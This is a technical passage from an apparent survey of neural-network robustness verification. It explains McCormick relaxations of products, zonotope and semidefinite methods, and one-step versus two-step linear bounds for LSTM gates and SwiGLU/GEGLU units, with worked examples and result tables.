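To choose a plane, the rule needs a tighter range for L2 − L1 than the box provides. A verifier could get one by back-substituting the whole expression. In the earlier case, the box gives y the range [−1, 2], but y is never below 1.5. Back-substitution can then show that 3x + 2y − 7 lies in [−1, 6], and the rule selects L2, the better plane for the product alone.

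Liu and colleagues do not describe this step. They compute l and u from the separate bounds on each query and key entry. Those bounds and the ends of the box both come from the preceding operations. If they are the same, every comparison is a tie, which the rule does not cover.

r-BuFFeT's results do differ from the baseline's, so the implementation must be resolving the ties somehow. It may use tighter ranges than the formula suggests, rounding errors may decide, or all ties may go to the same side. The last explanation is plausible because the paper's appendix describes the rule for ordinary ReLUs as slope 0 if the negative part is larger and slope 1 otherwise. Applied to products, that version would select L2 and U2 every time. Until someone checks the code, it is hard to say whether r-BuFFeT's gains come from choosing well or from simply using the other pair of planes.

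### What BuFFeT achieved

The experiments cover 10 models that classify the sentiment of SST and Yelp reviews. Eight are Transformers with 1, 2, 3 or 6 layers, and two are versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with 4 layers. Each task is to find the certified radius for one word of a review. There are 140 tasks per model, or 1,400 in total.

With one layer, the three methods perform about the same on SST, and both versions of BuFFeT are slightly ahead on Yelp. The advantage grows with depth. At six layers, r-BuFFeT certifies a radius up to 1.8 times the baseline's, and o-BuFFeT certifies one up to 3.6 times the baseline's. On TinyBERT, the largest gain is about 2.7 times. These figures come from the best individual tasks, so typical gains are smaller.

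The growth with depth makes sense if better planes in early layers narrow the boxes in later layers, as in the example with the gate v.

The table gives the average time per task in seconds.

| Model | SST: baseline | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT | Yelp: baseline | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 2.68 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 12.97 |
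| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 | 0.92 | 1.26 | 77.61 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 | 8.05 | 9.43 | 673.42 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 | 2.29 | 3.34 | 175.38 |

r-BuFFeT takes 1.1 to 1.7 times as long as the baseline, and o-BuFFeT takes 33 to 97 times as long. Each gradient step takes about as long as one baseline run, so the second ratio is roughly the number of steps. It doesn't grow with the number of layers.

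r-BuFFeT does worse than the baseline in a few tasks on the six-layer Yelp model and on both TinyBERT models, and o-BuFFeT does worse in only one task, on the three-layer Yelp model.

The o-BuFFeT failure is probably avoidable. Liu and colleagues plot the margin over 1,000 steps for three Yelp problems. In the first, the search starts from random slopes, and the bound becomes positive after about 100 steps but overtakes the baseline only after about 600. In another, which the baseline can't prove, the bound becomes positive only after about 800 steps. A search that starts from L1 and U1 would match the baseline at step 0, and keeping the best bound would ensure that it never does worse. Liu and colleagues suggest this starting point as future work.

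They did use it in a smaller experiment on the three-layer SST model, with the radius fixed and 100 steps of tuning. o-BuFFeT improved the lower bound on the margin by only 0.46% on average. A tighter bound for the softmax improved it by 1.18%, and the two together by 1.61%. A gain in margin isn't directly comparable to a gain in radius, but the result suggests that tuning the planes often helps only a little in shallow models. Huang and colleagues also found almost no gain on one-layer SST models in the tests described earlier.

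Tuning the blend seems worth the time when the model is deep and a proof narrowly fails, but for a shallow model a fixed blend often gives nearly as tight a bound.

### The limit at the centre of the box

The gap between the product and a lower blend is

α(x − x_L)(y − y_L) + (1 − α)(x_U − x)(y_U − y).

At the centre of the box, all four distances equal the radii, so the gap is r_x r_y for every α. By the earlier volume argument, no plane that is sound on the whole box comes closer to the product there.

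This limit can block a proof. Suppose both factors depend on one input s in [−1, 1], with x = 2 + s and y = 0.5 + 1.5s, and the network computes

h = xy − 3.5s = 1 + 1.5s².

The true minimum of h is 1, at s = 0, where the factors are at the centre of their box. Replacing xy with the lower blend gives h ≥ −0.5 + (3 − 6α)s. The best weight, α = 1/2, gives a bound of −0.5. The property h > 0 is true, but no α can prove it on this box, and neither can a solver that uses all four planes. To prove it, the verifier needs a narrower interval for at least one of the factors.

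## Why the bounds loosen with wider intervals and longer sums

The bound on h = xy − 3.5s was 1.5 below the true minimum because every blend of planes differs from the product by r_x r_y at the centre of the box. The effect of such errors on a proof depends on the widths of the intervals, whether the two factors share inputs, and how many products the network adds together. Narrower intervals help in every case. A verifier can also reduce errors from shared inputs without narrowing the intervals if it tracks the dependence.

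### Interval width

Suppose every network input can change by up to ε, and the two factors have radii r_x = aε and r_y = bε. The largest gap between the product and either side of its McCormick envelope is then abε², so doubling ε makes the gap four times as large.

By contrast, if an unstable ReLU's input interval has centre c and radius r, the upper line is farthest from the function at 0, where the gap is (r² − c²)/(2r). For c = 0 this is r/2, which only doubles when ε doubles. The table compares the ReLU and product gaps when all intervals have radius r.

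| Radius r | Product, r² | ReLU centred at 0, r/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.5 |

The two gaps are equal at r = 1/2. If the ReLU's input has radius kε, they are equal at ε = k/(2ab), so larger weights on the factors move this crossover to a smaller perturbation.

This compares a product with a single unstable neuron. The gaps of whole layers differ less at small radii, because most ReLUs are then stable and add no error. If the centres of the ReLU inputs are spread evenly over [−1, 1], the average gap across the layer is also quadratic, at r²/3 for r up to 1. Once every neuron is unstable, the average approaches r/2, while the gap of a product keeps growing as r². Products therefore seem to have the larger gap at large radii, but a layer of products may not always have the smaller gap at small radii.

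Near the centre, the product changes by up to about |m_y|r_x + |m_x|r_y, which is linear in ε. In the running example this change is 3.5, and the gap of 1.5 is 43% of it. Shrinking both widths to a tenth reduces the change to 0.35 and the gap to 0.015, which is 4% of the change.

Curved bounds reduce the average error but not the error at the centre. Huang and colleagues derive the best convex quadratic lower bound on a product,

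xy + (r_y/2r_x)(x − m_x)² + (r_x/2r_y)(y − m_y)² − r_x r_y.

Its average gap is two thirds of r_x r_y, compared with r_x r_y for a single McCormick plane and one third of r_x r_y for the full envelope. At the centre, the squared terms are zero, so the gap is again r_x r_y.

### Loose intervals feed the next product

The radii in these formulas come from the verifier's intervals, which can be much wider than the true ranges. Suppose the next layer has a product with f = xy − x/2 − 2y, from the running example, as one factor. The table gives the centre gap of that product for three intervals on f.

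| Interval for f | Radius | Multiplied by a gate in [0, 1] | Multiplied by a quantity with the same interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range, [−2.5, 0.5] | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| Planes L1 and U1, [−5.5, 3.5] | 4.5 | 2.25 | 20.25 |
| Interval arithmetic, [−8.5, 7.5] | 8 | 4 | 64 |

With L1 and U1, the interval is three times too wide. The new gap is then three times too large if the other factor is a gate with an exact interval, and nine times too large if the other factor is as loose as f. Attention scores are an example of the second case, because the queries and keys both come from the same earlier layers. This is probably one reason the certified radii of Transformers fell so quickly with depth in Shi and colleagues' experiments.

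### Factors that share inputs

Let x = 2 + t and y = 0.5 − 1.5t for an input t in [−1, 1]. The factors have the same box as the running example, but the network only reaches the diagonal from (1, 2) to (3, −1). On this diagonal

xy = 1 − 2.5t − 1.5t²,

which has its maximum of about 2.04 at t = −5/6. In terms of t, the upper planes are U1 = 2.5 + 0.5t and U2 = 2.5 − 5.5t. The weight α = 11/12 cancels the slopes and leaves the constant 2.5.

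| Method | Upper bound on xy |
|---|---|
| U2 | 8 |
| Interval arithmetic | 6 |
| Middle blend | 5 |
| U1 | 3 |
| Best blend, or a solver with both planes | 2.5 |
| True maximum | 2.04 |

U1 and U2 both equal 2.5 at t = 0, so no blend of them can get below 2.5. The network never produces the corners (1, −1) and (3, 2), which force the planes this high.

Here the lower bounds L1 and L2 both become −0.5 − 2.5t, the straight line between the ends of the curve, and its minimum of −3 is the true minimum. For the function h from the previous section, y = 0.5 + 1.5s, so the factors rise together and the lower bound is the loose one.

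If the verifier has both factors as linear functions of t, it can bound their product as a function of t. The curve above is concave, so any tangent line is a sound upper bound. The tangent at t = −5/6 is horizontal and gives the true maximum.

A square is the extreme case, because both factors are the same quantity. For y² with y in [−1, 2], the planes become L1 = −2y − 1 and L2 = 4y − 4, which are the tangents to y² at the two ends of the interval. Every blend strictly between them lies below the curve everywhere. The tangent at an interior point p has the equation 2py − p², and the blend with the same slope is lower than this tangent by

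(p − y_L)(y_U − p).

At p = 0, the tangent gives y² ≥ 0 and the blend gives y² ≥ −2, a difference of 2. No other blend has a higher minimum, and a solver that uses both planes also gets a minimum of −2. On the upper side, U1 and U2 both equal y + 2, the line between the ends of the curve, which is the tightest linear upper bound. A verifier should therefore use tangents as its lower bounds on squares.

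### Sums of products

Adding many products does not by itself loosen the bounds. If no variable appears in more than one product and all the variables vary independently, the minimum of the sum is the sum of the separate minima, even after adding a linear function of the variables. Bounding each product separately is then exact on the box, provided the verifier uses both planes or the best weights. For example, 64 products of independent factors in [−1, 1] have a sum in [−64, 64], and the planes give exactly this range.

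Bounding each product separately can give loose bounds on their sum when the products depend on the same inputs. For example, ts + s(−t) is always 0, but if t and s are in [−1, 1], the separate bounds are [−1, 1] for each term and therefore [−2, 2] for the sum.

The bounds on an attention score with d products and n perturbed inputs can be much looser. To estimate this looseness for random weights, let the inputs δ_1, …, δ_n lie in [−1, 1], and let the query and key be q = Aδ and k = Bδ, where A and B are d × n matrices of independent standard normal numbers. The interval for each factor is then centred at zero.

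1. The radius of a query entry is the sum of the absolute values in its row of A. A standard normal number has an average absolute value of √(2/π), so the radius is about n√(2/π). The same holds for the key entries.
2. At δ = 0, every upper plane for a product equals the product of the two radii, about (2/π)n². The termwise bound on the score, the sum of the separate bounds, is therefore about (2/π)dn² with the best weights.
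3. The true score is at most the length of q times the length of k. A large random matrix of this size stretches a vector by a factor of at most about √n + √d, and δ has length at most √n. The score is therefore at most about n(√n + √d)².
4. The termwise bound exceeds the true extreme by a factor of at least about (2/π)dn/(√n + √d)².

For n = d = 64, the termwise bound is about 167,000, while the true extreme is at most about 16,400, roughly a tenth of that. The true gap is probably larger, because step 3 assumes that a single input stretches both matrices as much as possible and makes q and k point the same way. Trained weights are not random, so the gap in a real network may be quite different.

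The estimate also covers only the quadratic part of the score. When the centres are not zero, the score has a linear part too, and back-substitution adds its coefficients across all d products before computing the worst case. At small ε the linear part dominates, so the final bound can still be close to the true value.

### Termwise bounds compared with the convex hull

Products can also share factors. Luedtke and colleagues study this case for variables that range independently over a box. They compare the thickness of the termwise relaxation (the distance between its upper and lower bounds at a point) with that of the convex hull of the whole sum.

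A sum of products defines a graph with one node for each variable and one edge for each product. If all the coefficients are positive, the termwise upper bound is the tightest possible concave upper bound, and the termwise relaxation is at most 2 − 2/χ times as thick as the hull. Here χ is the smallest number of colours needed to give neighbouring nodes different colours, rounded up to an even number. The relaxation is therefore always less than twice as thick as the hull, and it is equally thick when two colours are enough, as when every product multiplies a query entry by a key entry.

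Mixed signs are worse. Luedtke and colleagues give a four-variable example which, with its variables rescaled to [−1, 1], is

p(u − v) + q(u + v).

The true maximum is 2, because |u − v| + |u + v| is at most 2, but bounding the four products separately gives 4. This pattern occurs when two attention weights multiply the same two value entries and back-substitution gives the products coefficients 1 and −1 for one attention weight and 1 and 1 for the other.

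When the coefficients have mixed signs, Luedtke and colleagues proved that the ratio is at most the number of variables n. They also measured the worst ratio for 4,000 random graphs with seven variables. In the mixed case, each coefficient was −1 with probability 1/4 and 1 otherwise.

| Share of possible products present | Positive: average | Positive: largest | Mixed: average | Mixed: largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
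| 0.2–0.3 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 1.09 | 2.00 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 2.25 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 1.72 | 1.75 | 2.26 | 3.00 |

The ratios rise as more of the possible products appear. A related theorem shows that removing a product never increases the difference between the two thicknesses. None of the mixed cases came near the limit of 7, and Luedtke and colleagues asked whether a constant bounds the ratio for every n.

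Boland, Dey and colleagues (2015) proved in *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* that no such constant exists. When the sum contains the product of every pair of n variables, each with a random coefficient of 1 or −1, the ratio at the centre of the box is at least √n/4 with probability approaching 1 as n grows. With variables in [0, 1], the termwise thickness there is n(n − 1)/4, half the sum of the absolute coefficients. The hull's thickness is only of order n^1.5 because positive and negative products partly cancel. The ratio never exceeds 600√n, so the worst-case ratio grows at the rate √n, though the constant 600 is too large to be useful for a verifier.

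Boland and colleagues also show that the termwise relaxation equals the hull exactly when every cycle in the graph contains an even number of positive products and an even number of negative ones. A graph without cycles always satisfies this condition. In a single attention score, each query entry is multiplied by only one key entry, so the graph has no cycles and termwise bounding loses no tightness if the entries vary independently. The factor of 10 in the estimate above came entirely from the entries' shared inputs.

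A ratio can exaggerate how loose the bounds are when the true range is tiny. The 2017 paper *Error bounds for monomial convexification in polynomial optimization* uses the absolute gap partly because the relative gap can go to infinity where the absolute gap cannot. In the example ts + s(−t), the ratio is infinite but the absolute error is only 2. A proof depends on the absolute error because the verifier has to get the lower bound on the margin above zero.

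### Zonotopes

A zonotope stores each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of symbols δ_i, each between −1 and 1. Different quantities use the same symbols, so the verifier can see which inputs they share. If x has coefficients a_i and y has coefficients b_i, then

xy = m_x m_y + Σ_i (m_y a_i + m_x b_i)δ_i + Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j δ_i δ_j.

The verifier keeps the linear part unchanged. An ordinary zonotope cannot represent the products of symbols in the last sum, so the verifier replaces that sum with an interval and adds a new symbol for the error. The simplest interval is ±r_x r_y, which gives the two middle blends.

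The interval can be narrowed because the square of a symbol lies in [0, 1], not [−1, 1]. Combining the terms in δ_i δ_j and δ_j δ_i into one term can narrow it further, because the two parts of the combined coefficient, a_i b_j + a_j b_i, may cancel. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves the resulting bound for any quadratic function of the symbols.

For x = 2 + t and y = 0.5 − 1.5t, it gives an upper bound of 3.5, which is tighter than the 5 from the middle blend but looser than the 2.5 from the best blend. It is loose because it bounds −2.5t and −1.5t² separately, although they reach their maxima at different values of t.

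The gain is larger for sums, because the verifier can add the coefficients of δ_i δ_j over all d products before taking absolute values. With the random weights from the earlier estimate, this reduces the termwise bound on the score by a factor of about 2√(d/π). For d = 64, the factor is about 9, and the bound falls from about 167,000 to about 18,500. But the verifier has to compute a coefficient for each of the roughly n²/2 pairs of symbols, which is a lot of work to repeat for every score in a large Transformer.

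DeepT is the best-known zonotope verifier for Transformers. In *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) extended zonotopes to perturbations measured by the sum of absolute changes or by Euclidean length, and added rules for softmax and dot products. They reported average certified radii 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. DeepT was also the first verifier to certify Transformers on long texts in which an attacker may replace every word with a synonym.

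Huang and colleagues judge DeepT less favourably. They consider it much more efficient than the 2020 verifier based on backward propagation, but no better in its verification results. The two claims may refer to different baselines, since the 2020 work included both a purely backward method and a faster combination of forward and backward passes. A zonotope also fixes the error term of each product during the forward pass, so it cannot adapt that term to the final property as tuned planes can.

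### Keeping the quadratic terms

A polynomial zonotope also stores products of symbols. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes that multiplication is then exact, unlike with ordinary zonotopes.

The drawback is that multiplying factors with h₁ and h₂ terms can add h₁h₂ new terms. Two factors with 64 terms each produce up to 4,096 new terms, and multiplying two such results produces up to about 17 million. Zhang and colleagues limit this growth by keeping the largest terms and replacing the rest with independent errors. In their tests, keeping 16 terms gave nearly exact results.

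Their experiments test whether an attention head keeps its strongest weight on the same word for every input in the region. The table shows the percentage of cases proved. The attack column gives an upper limit on that percentage, because it counts the cases in which a search found no counterexample.

| Model and layer | ε | Interval arithmetic | CROWN | Polynomial zonotope | Attack limit | Seconds per sample |
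|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small synthetic model, first | 0.02 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 85.0 | 85.0 | under 0.1 |
| BERT-tiny, second | 0.002 | 3.8 | 51.2 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, first | 0.001 | 52.3 | 43.5 | 70.2 | 72.7 | about 5 |
| GPT-2, second | 0.001 | 26.9 | 0.2 | 47.9 | 78.1 | about 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, second | 0.0005 | 10.7 | 0.8 | 41.1 | 90.9 | about 2,700 |

In the first layer, the polynomial zonotope keeps the query–key products exact and comes close to the attack limit, which is good evidence that shared inputs account for much of the looseness. Zhang and colleagues trace CROWN's near-total failure in the second layer of GPT-2 to a different cause, back-substitution through softmax.

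The second-layer results need more caution because they are not strict proofs. To avoid the growth in terms, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation plus an error term. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues estimate the size of that error from samples, which can miss the worst case, and multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. They also give an analytical error bound, but it is looser.

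Other work on richer zonotopes also trades accuracy for speed. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) give a polynomial-time dot product for hybrid constrained zonotopes, which had been unusable for large language models. The faster operations loosen the bounds, and the researchers leave this problem to future work.

### Using the sum of the attention weights

The dependence in attention outputs is easier to exploit because the attention weights in each row add up to 1. When other linear constraints tie the variables together, McCormick planes no longer describe the convex hull and often give poor bounds (Khademnia, 2023, *Convexification of Bilinear Terms over Network Polytopes*).

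Suppose three attention weights, which sum to 1, each lie in [0.2, 0.6] and multiply the values 10, 11 and 12. Bounding the terms separately puts the output in [6.6, 19.8], although a weighted average of these values must lie in [10, 12]. Zhang and colleagues instead use a greedy rule that sets every weight to its lower bound, then assigns the remaining 0.4 to the largest value first. This gives an upper bound of 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 11 + 0.6 × 12 = 11.4. Starting with the smallest value gives a lower bound of 10.6.

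Back-substitution can get part of this benefit without a new algorithm. Since the weights add up to 1, subtracting a constant from every value and adding it back to the weighted sum does not change the output. Subtracting 11 leaves the values −1, 0 and 1, and the separate bounds then give 11 ± 0.4. This matches the greedy rule's interval here, but the two do not always agree. A constant near the middle of the values seems a sensible default.

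### Bounding the whole function

Another approach is to skip the separate products and bound the final function directly. Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, do this for networks whose only nonlinearity is multiplication. They add a term to the margin g that is never positive inside the input region:

g(z) + c Σ_i (z_i − l_i)(z_i − u_i).

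Here l_i and u_i are the ends of each input's range. If 2c exceeds the size of the most negative curvature of g anywhere in the region, the new function is convex, and gradient descent finds its minimum, which is a lower bound on g. This method is called α-convexification in the literature, but its α, written c here, is unrelated to the mixing weight. The function h = 1 + 1.5s² is already convex, so c can be 0, and the method finds the true minimum of 1, which no blend of planes could reach.

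The largest error is cnε² for n inputs with radius ε, so it still grows with the square of the radius. The table compares the percentage of test images that each method proved robust. DeepT-Fast is a faster version of DeepT.

| Network | ε | Interval arithmetic | DeepT-Fast | Whole function | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, degree 4 | 0.015 | 0 | 91.3 (2.3 s) | 96.3 (50 s) | 96.4 |
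| MNIST, degree 4 | 0.026 | 0 | 59.7 (3.7 s) | 92.9 (69 s) | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2 | 1/255 | 0 | 23.3 (2.0 s) | 44.4 (136 s) | 44.6 |
| CIFAR-10, degree 2 | 2/255 | 0 | 1.4 (0.6 s) | 25.4 (89 s) | 27.5 |

On CIFAR-10, doubling ε lowers the upper limit by about two fifths but removes almost all of DeepT-Fast's proofs, as expected from an error that grows with ε². The whole-function method, which combines its bound with splitting, proves nearly everything provable in these four cases but takes 19 to 148 times as long. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared the bounds without splitting. The whole-function bound was tighter at small ε for every degree from 2 to 7, but interval arithmetic was sometimes tighter at large ε and high degree, probably because the whole-function method uses interval arithmetic to estimate the curvature.

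### Relaxations that couple products

A solver can also keep separate variables for the products and add constraints that link them. In the example with x = 2 + t and y = 0.5 − 1.5t, replacing t² with a variable z turns the product into 1 − 2.5t − 1.5z, and the convex constraint z ≥ t² is enough to recover the true maximum of 2.04.

A semidefinite relaxation extends this to all pairs of variables. It puts the variables that stand for their products in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means that the square of any weighted sum of the original variables, when computed from these products, cannot be negative. The matrix has a row and a column for every variable, so the number of entries grows with the square of the number of variables.

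Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, couple only selected products. They bound each one with the four McCormick planes and also require that the square of the variable for xy not exceed the variable for x² times the variable for y². The comparison below uses an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 units and ε = 0.1.

| Relaxation | Images proved robust | Minutes per image |
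|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 12.31% | – |
| Selected products coupled | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Full semidefinite relaxation | 86.15% | 328.98 |
| Cheapest relaxation first, semidefinite last | 86.15% | 45.06 |
| Upper limit from attacks | 90.00% | – |

The coupled relaxation closes a little over half of the gap between the linear program and the semidefinite relaxation, and it runs about 1,000 times faster than the latter. The last method runs the semidefinite solver only for the competing classes that the faster relaxations can't rule out. The tested networks are ReLU networks without multiplications, and the products are extra variables that link neurons to each other and to the inputs. The results show how much coupling can help in these networks, but not how it affects attention or gates.

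Mixing relaxations gave a similar compromise on general quadratic problems. Liu and colleagues trained a policy to choose a relaxation for each term. Its bounds were on average 3.70% below those of strengthened semidefinite relaxations, but the problems to solve were much smaller.

For a network with hundreds of thousands of products, the full semidefinite relaxation is infeasible, and even the selective version needs a conic solver for each property. Merging the coefficients of shared inputs and centring the attention values fit more easily into a verifier based on bound propagation, so they are better to try first.

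## Bounding gated units: LSTM gates and SwiGLU

A verifier can bound a gated unit, act(u) · v, in two ways. In a two-step bound, it bounds the activation above and below with lines, then uses McCormick planes for the product. In a one-step bound, it treats the whole unit as a single function of u and v and looks for planes that bound it directly.

The two-step bound needs only components that a verifier already has. But the error of the line adds to the error of the plane, even where a single well-chosen plane would have avoided one of them.

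### Planes fitted to LSTM gates

The earliest verifiers for LSTMs used one-step bounds on σ(u)v and σ(u)tanh(w), where u and w are the values before the activations and v is the previous cell state.

POPQORN (Ko et al., 2019) looks for one plane above and one plane below each function. Sound planes always exist, since the function's minimum over the box is a constant lower bound and its maximum is a constant upper bound. POPQORN uses gradient descent to search for tilted planes that fit better, but this is slow. On a server with 16 graphics cards, computing bounds for 1,000 samples took about four hours for LSTMs that read an image in 4 pieces, called frames, and a day for LSTMs with 14 frames.

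The certified radii were also much smaller than the changes the attacks needed. For LSTMs with 32 hidden units that classify handwritten MNIST digits, the average certified radius was 0.0202 per pixel with 4 frames and 0.0099 with 14. The attacks needed average changes of 0.2546 and 0.3148. The ratio grew from about 13 to 32, although some of that may be due to weak attacks.

PROVER, the tool presented in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaces the gradient search for each plane with a small linear program. For a lower plane, it works as follows:

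1. Sample points in the box (100 in the experiments) and find the plane that stays below the function at those points with the smallest total gap.
2. Compute the largest amount by which this plane exceeds the function anywhere in the box.
3. Lower the plane by that amount, which makes it sound.

Step 2 has to be exact. For σ(u)v, the second derivative in v is zero and the mixed derivative is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which is never zero. The function minus a plane therefore has no maximum or minimum inside the box, so PROVER only has to check the boundary. The function is linear along the edges where u is fixed, so only their ends matter. Along an edge where v is fixed, the candidates solve

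σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) = a/v,

where a is the plane's slope in u. This is a quadratic equation in σ(u). For σ(u)tanh(w), stationary points can also occur inside the box, and PROVER finds them as roots of a fourth-degree equation.

PROVER can also combine several planes. It repeats the sampling on four triangles, two from each diagonal of the box, which gives four planes in addition to the one for the whole box. It then tunes the weights of the five planes by gradient descent on the final bound. On a plain product, the two triangles on either side of the appropriate diagonal would give L1 and L2, so this earlier mixture resembles the blended planes.

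A toy example in the paper shows the effect. It has one LSTM cell, one input in [−1.2, 1.2] and two outputs, and the property is that the second output is larger. With one plane per side, the lower bound on the difference is −0.11, and the tuned mixture raises it to 0.01, which proves the property. (The interval printed for the second cell state, [−0.79, 0.62], must be a mistake, because the printed lower plane is not sound there. The cell state actually stays between 0.23 and 0.77, where the plane is sound.)

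On a 7-frame LSTM with a perturbation in the first frame, PROVER took 65 seconds per example with single planes and 348 seconds with mixtures, compared with 2,160 seconds for POPQORN. Both versions certified larger perturbations than POPQORN. The table shows how much the mixtures raised the percentage of MNIST images proved at ε = 0.01, for networks with 32 hidden units per layer.

| Frames | LSTM layers | Single planes | Tuned mixtures |
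|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 89 | 91 |
| 4 | 2 | 73 | 92 |
| 4 | 3 | 65 | 95 |
| 7 | 1 | 56 | 63 |

The gain grows with the number of layers, as it did for BuFFeT on Transformers. It also grows with the size of the perturbation. For the two-layer network at ε = 0.013, the figures are 39% and 89%.

### Separate bounds overtook fitted planes

In their GenBaB experiments, Shi and colleagues bound the sigmoid, the tanh and the product separately and tune the bounding lines and planes together. The table compares this two-step method, with and without GenBaB's splitting, to PROVER. Each entry is a number of images out of 100.

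| LSTM | PROVER | Separate bounds, tuned | With splitting | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 frames, 32 units | 63 | 82 | 84 | 98 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 32 units | 8 | 16 | 20 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 frames, 64 units | 3 | 9 | 14 | 100 |

The CIFAR-10 counts are low partly because Shi and colleagues removed every image that a plain pass could verify. The two-step method verifies more images than PROVER on all three networks, and splitting verifies only 2 to 5 more.

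The table shows that a well-tuned two-step bound can beat a one-step bound whose planes come from sampling. It does not establish that two-step bounds are tighter in general, because the two tools also differ in how they compute intermediate intervals, what they tune and how they search. The two-step method also has more parameters to tune, since each activation has its own lines and each product has its own mixing weights. A one-step bound with exact planes is a stronger baseline, and it is easy to derive for SwiGLU.

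### SwiGLU and GEGLU

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half of a Transformer's feed-forward layer with a gated unit. Write the layer's input as a row vector z. The two versions that gave the best predictions in pre-training are

- SwiGLU: (SiLU(zW) ⊙ zV)W₂
- GEGLU: (GELU(zW) ⊙ zV)W₂

The matrix W produces the gate's input, V produces the other factor, and W₂ takes weighted sums of the products. Neither layer has bias terms. The activations are SiLU(u) = uσ(u) and GELU(u) = uΦ(u), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u.

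A SwiGLU layer has three matrices, while the usual feed-forward layer has two, so Shazeer reduced the hidden size from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the number of parameters the same. Each layer therefore has 2,048 products of two variables for each position in the text.

Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, call the three matrices the gate, up and down projections. The activation in SwiGLU can include a parameter β, giving uσ(βu), but they note that most modern language models set β to 1. SwiGLU is standard in open models such as Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), while Google's Gemma uses a GELU gate.

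No one seems to have published a verification of a SwiGLU or GEGLU network using linear bounds. The formulas below follow from the same reasoning as the McCormick planes, and a small example shows how much the choice between them matters.

### Lines for the SiLU

The two-step bound needs a lower line and an upper line for the activation. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, use an identity that gives a lower line at once:

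SiLU(u) = u/2 + (u/2)tanh(u/2).

The last term is never negative, because u and tanh(u/2) have the same sign. The line u/2 is therefore a sound lower bound for every u, and it touches the curve at 0. The same line is a sound lower bound for GELU, because u(Φ(u) − 1/2) is never negative either.

The SiLU is convex between about −2.4 and 2.4. On any interval inside this range, every tangent is a sound lower line, and the line joining the curve's endpoints is the best upper line.

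The example uses a gate input u in [−1, 2] and a factor v in [−1, 1]. The upper line passes through the endpoint values SiLU(−1) = −0.269 and SiLU(2) = 1.762, so it is 0.677u + 0.408. The lower line is u/2.

Evaluating SiLU or GELU only at the ends of the input interval can produce unsound bounds, because neither function is monotonic. SiLU has its minimum of −0.278 at u = −1.278. If u ranges over [−3, 1], the values at the ends are −0.142 and 0.731, but the lower end of the gate's interval has to be −0.278. GELU has its minimum of −0.170 at u = −0.752, which lies inside the example's interval [−1, 2].

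The other mistake is to use the line between the SiLU's endpoints as an upper bound on an interval where the SiLU is not convex. On [2, 10], this line equals 4.851 at u = 5, which is below SiLU(5) = 4.967.

### The two-step bound, line by line

Let g = SiLU(u) be the activated gate, which lies in [−0.269, 1.762] in the example. Substituting g for x and v for y in the usual formulas gives the four McCormick planes for gv. In each plane, the coefficient of g is either v_L or v_U, and its sign determines which SiLU line replaces g.

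| Plane for gv | Coefficient of g | Line that replaces g | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 = −g − 0.269v − 0.269 | v_L = −1 | upper | −0.677u − 0.269v − 0.677 |
| L2 = g + 1.762v − 1.762 | v_U = 1 | lower | 0.5u + 1.762v − 1.762 |
| U1 = g − 0.269v + 0.269 | v_U = 1 | upper | 0.677u − 0.269v + 0.677 |
| U2 = −g + 1.762v + 1.762 | v_L = −1 | lower | −0.5u + 1.762v + 1.762 |

The third column follows the usual sign rule of back-substitution. If v is never negative, both lower planes use the lower line and both upper planes use the upper line.

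Blending the lower planes L1 and L2 before replacing g with its SiLU lines can give a tighter bound than blending them afterward. The blend has the coefficient αv_L + (1 − α)v_U on g, which is 1 − 2α in the example. At α = 1/2, g drops out and the plane becomes 0.746v − 1.015, with no error from the SiLU lines. Replacing g in L1 and L2 first uses the upper line in one and the lower line in the other, so the blend is looser by half the distance between the lines. Ordinary back-substitution avoids this because it processes the product before the activation.

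The plane from L2 is looser than it needs to be. Along the whole edge v = −1, it stays at least 0.762 below the surface, so part of it could move up without crossing the surface. At the corner u = 2, v = −1, for example, the unit's true output is −1.762, but the plane is at −2.523.

### The one-step bound

SiLU(u)v is linear in v when u is fixed. The difference between the function and a plane is then also linear in v, so its minimum over v is at v_L or v_U. A plane is therefore sound on the whole box if and only if it is sound on the two edges v = v_L and v = v_U.

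This two-edge test replaces the four-corner test for plain products because the SiLU is curved along both edges, so checking the corners alone is not enough. The test also works for σ(u)v in LSTM gates. It does not work directly for σ(u)tanh(w), which is curved in both u and w, but a verifier can set v = tanh(w) and bound the tanh separately.

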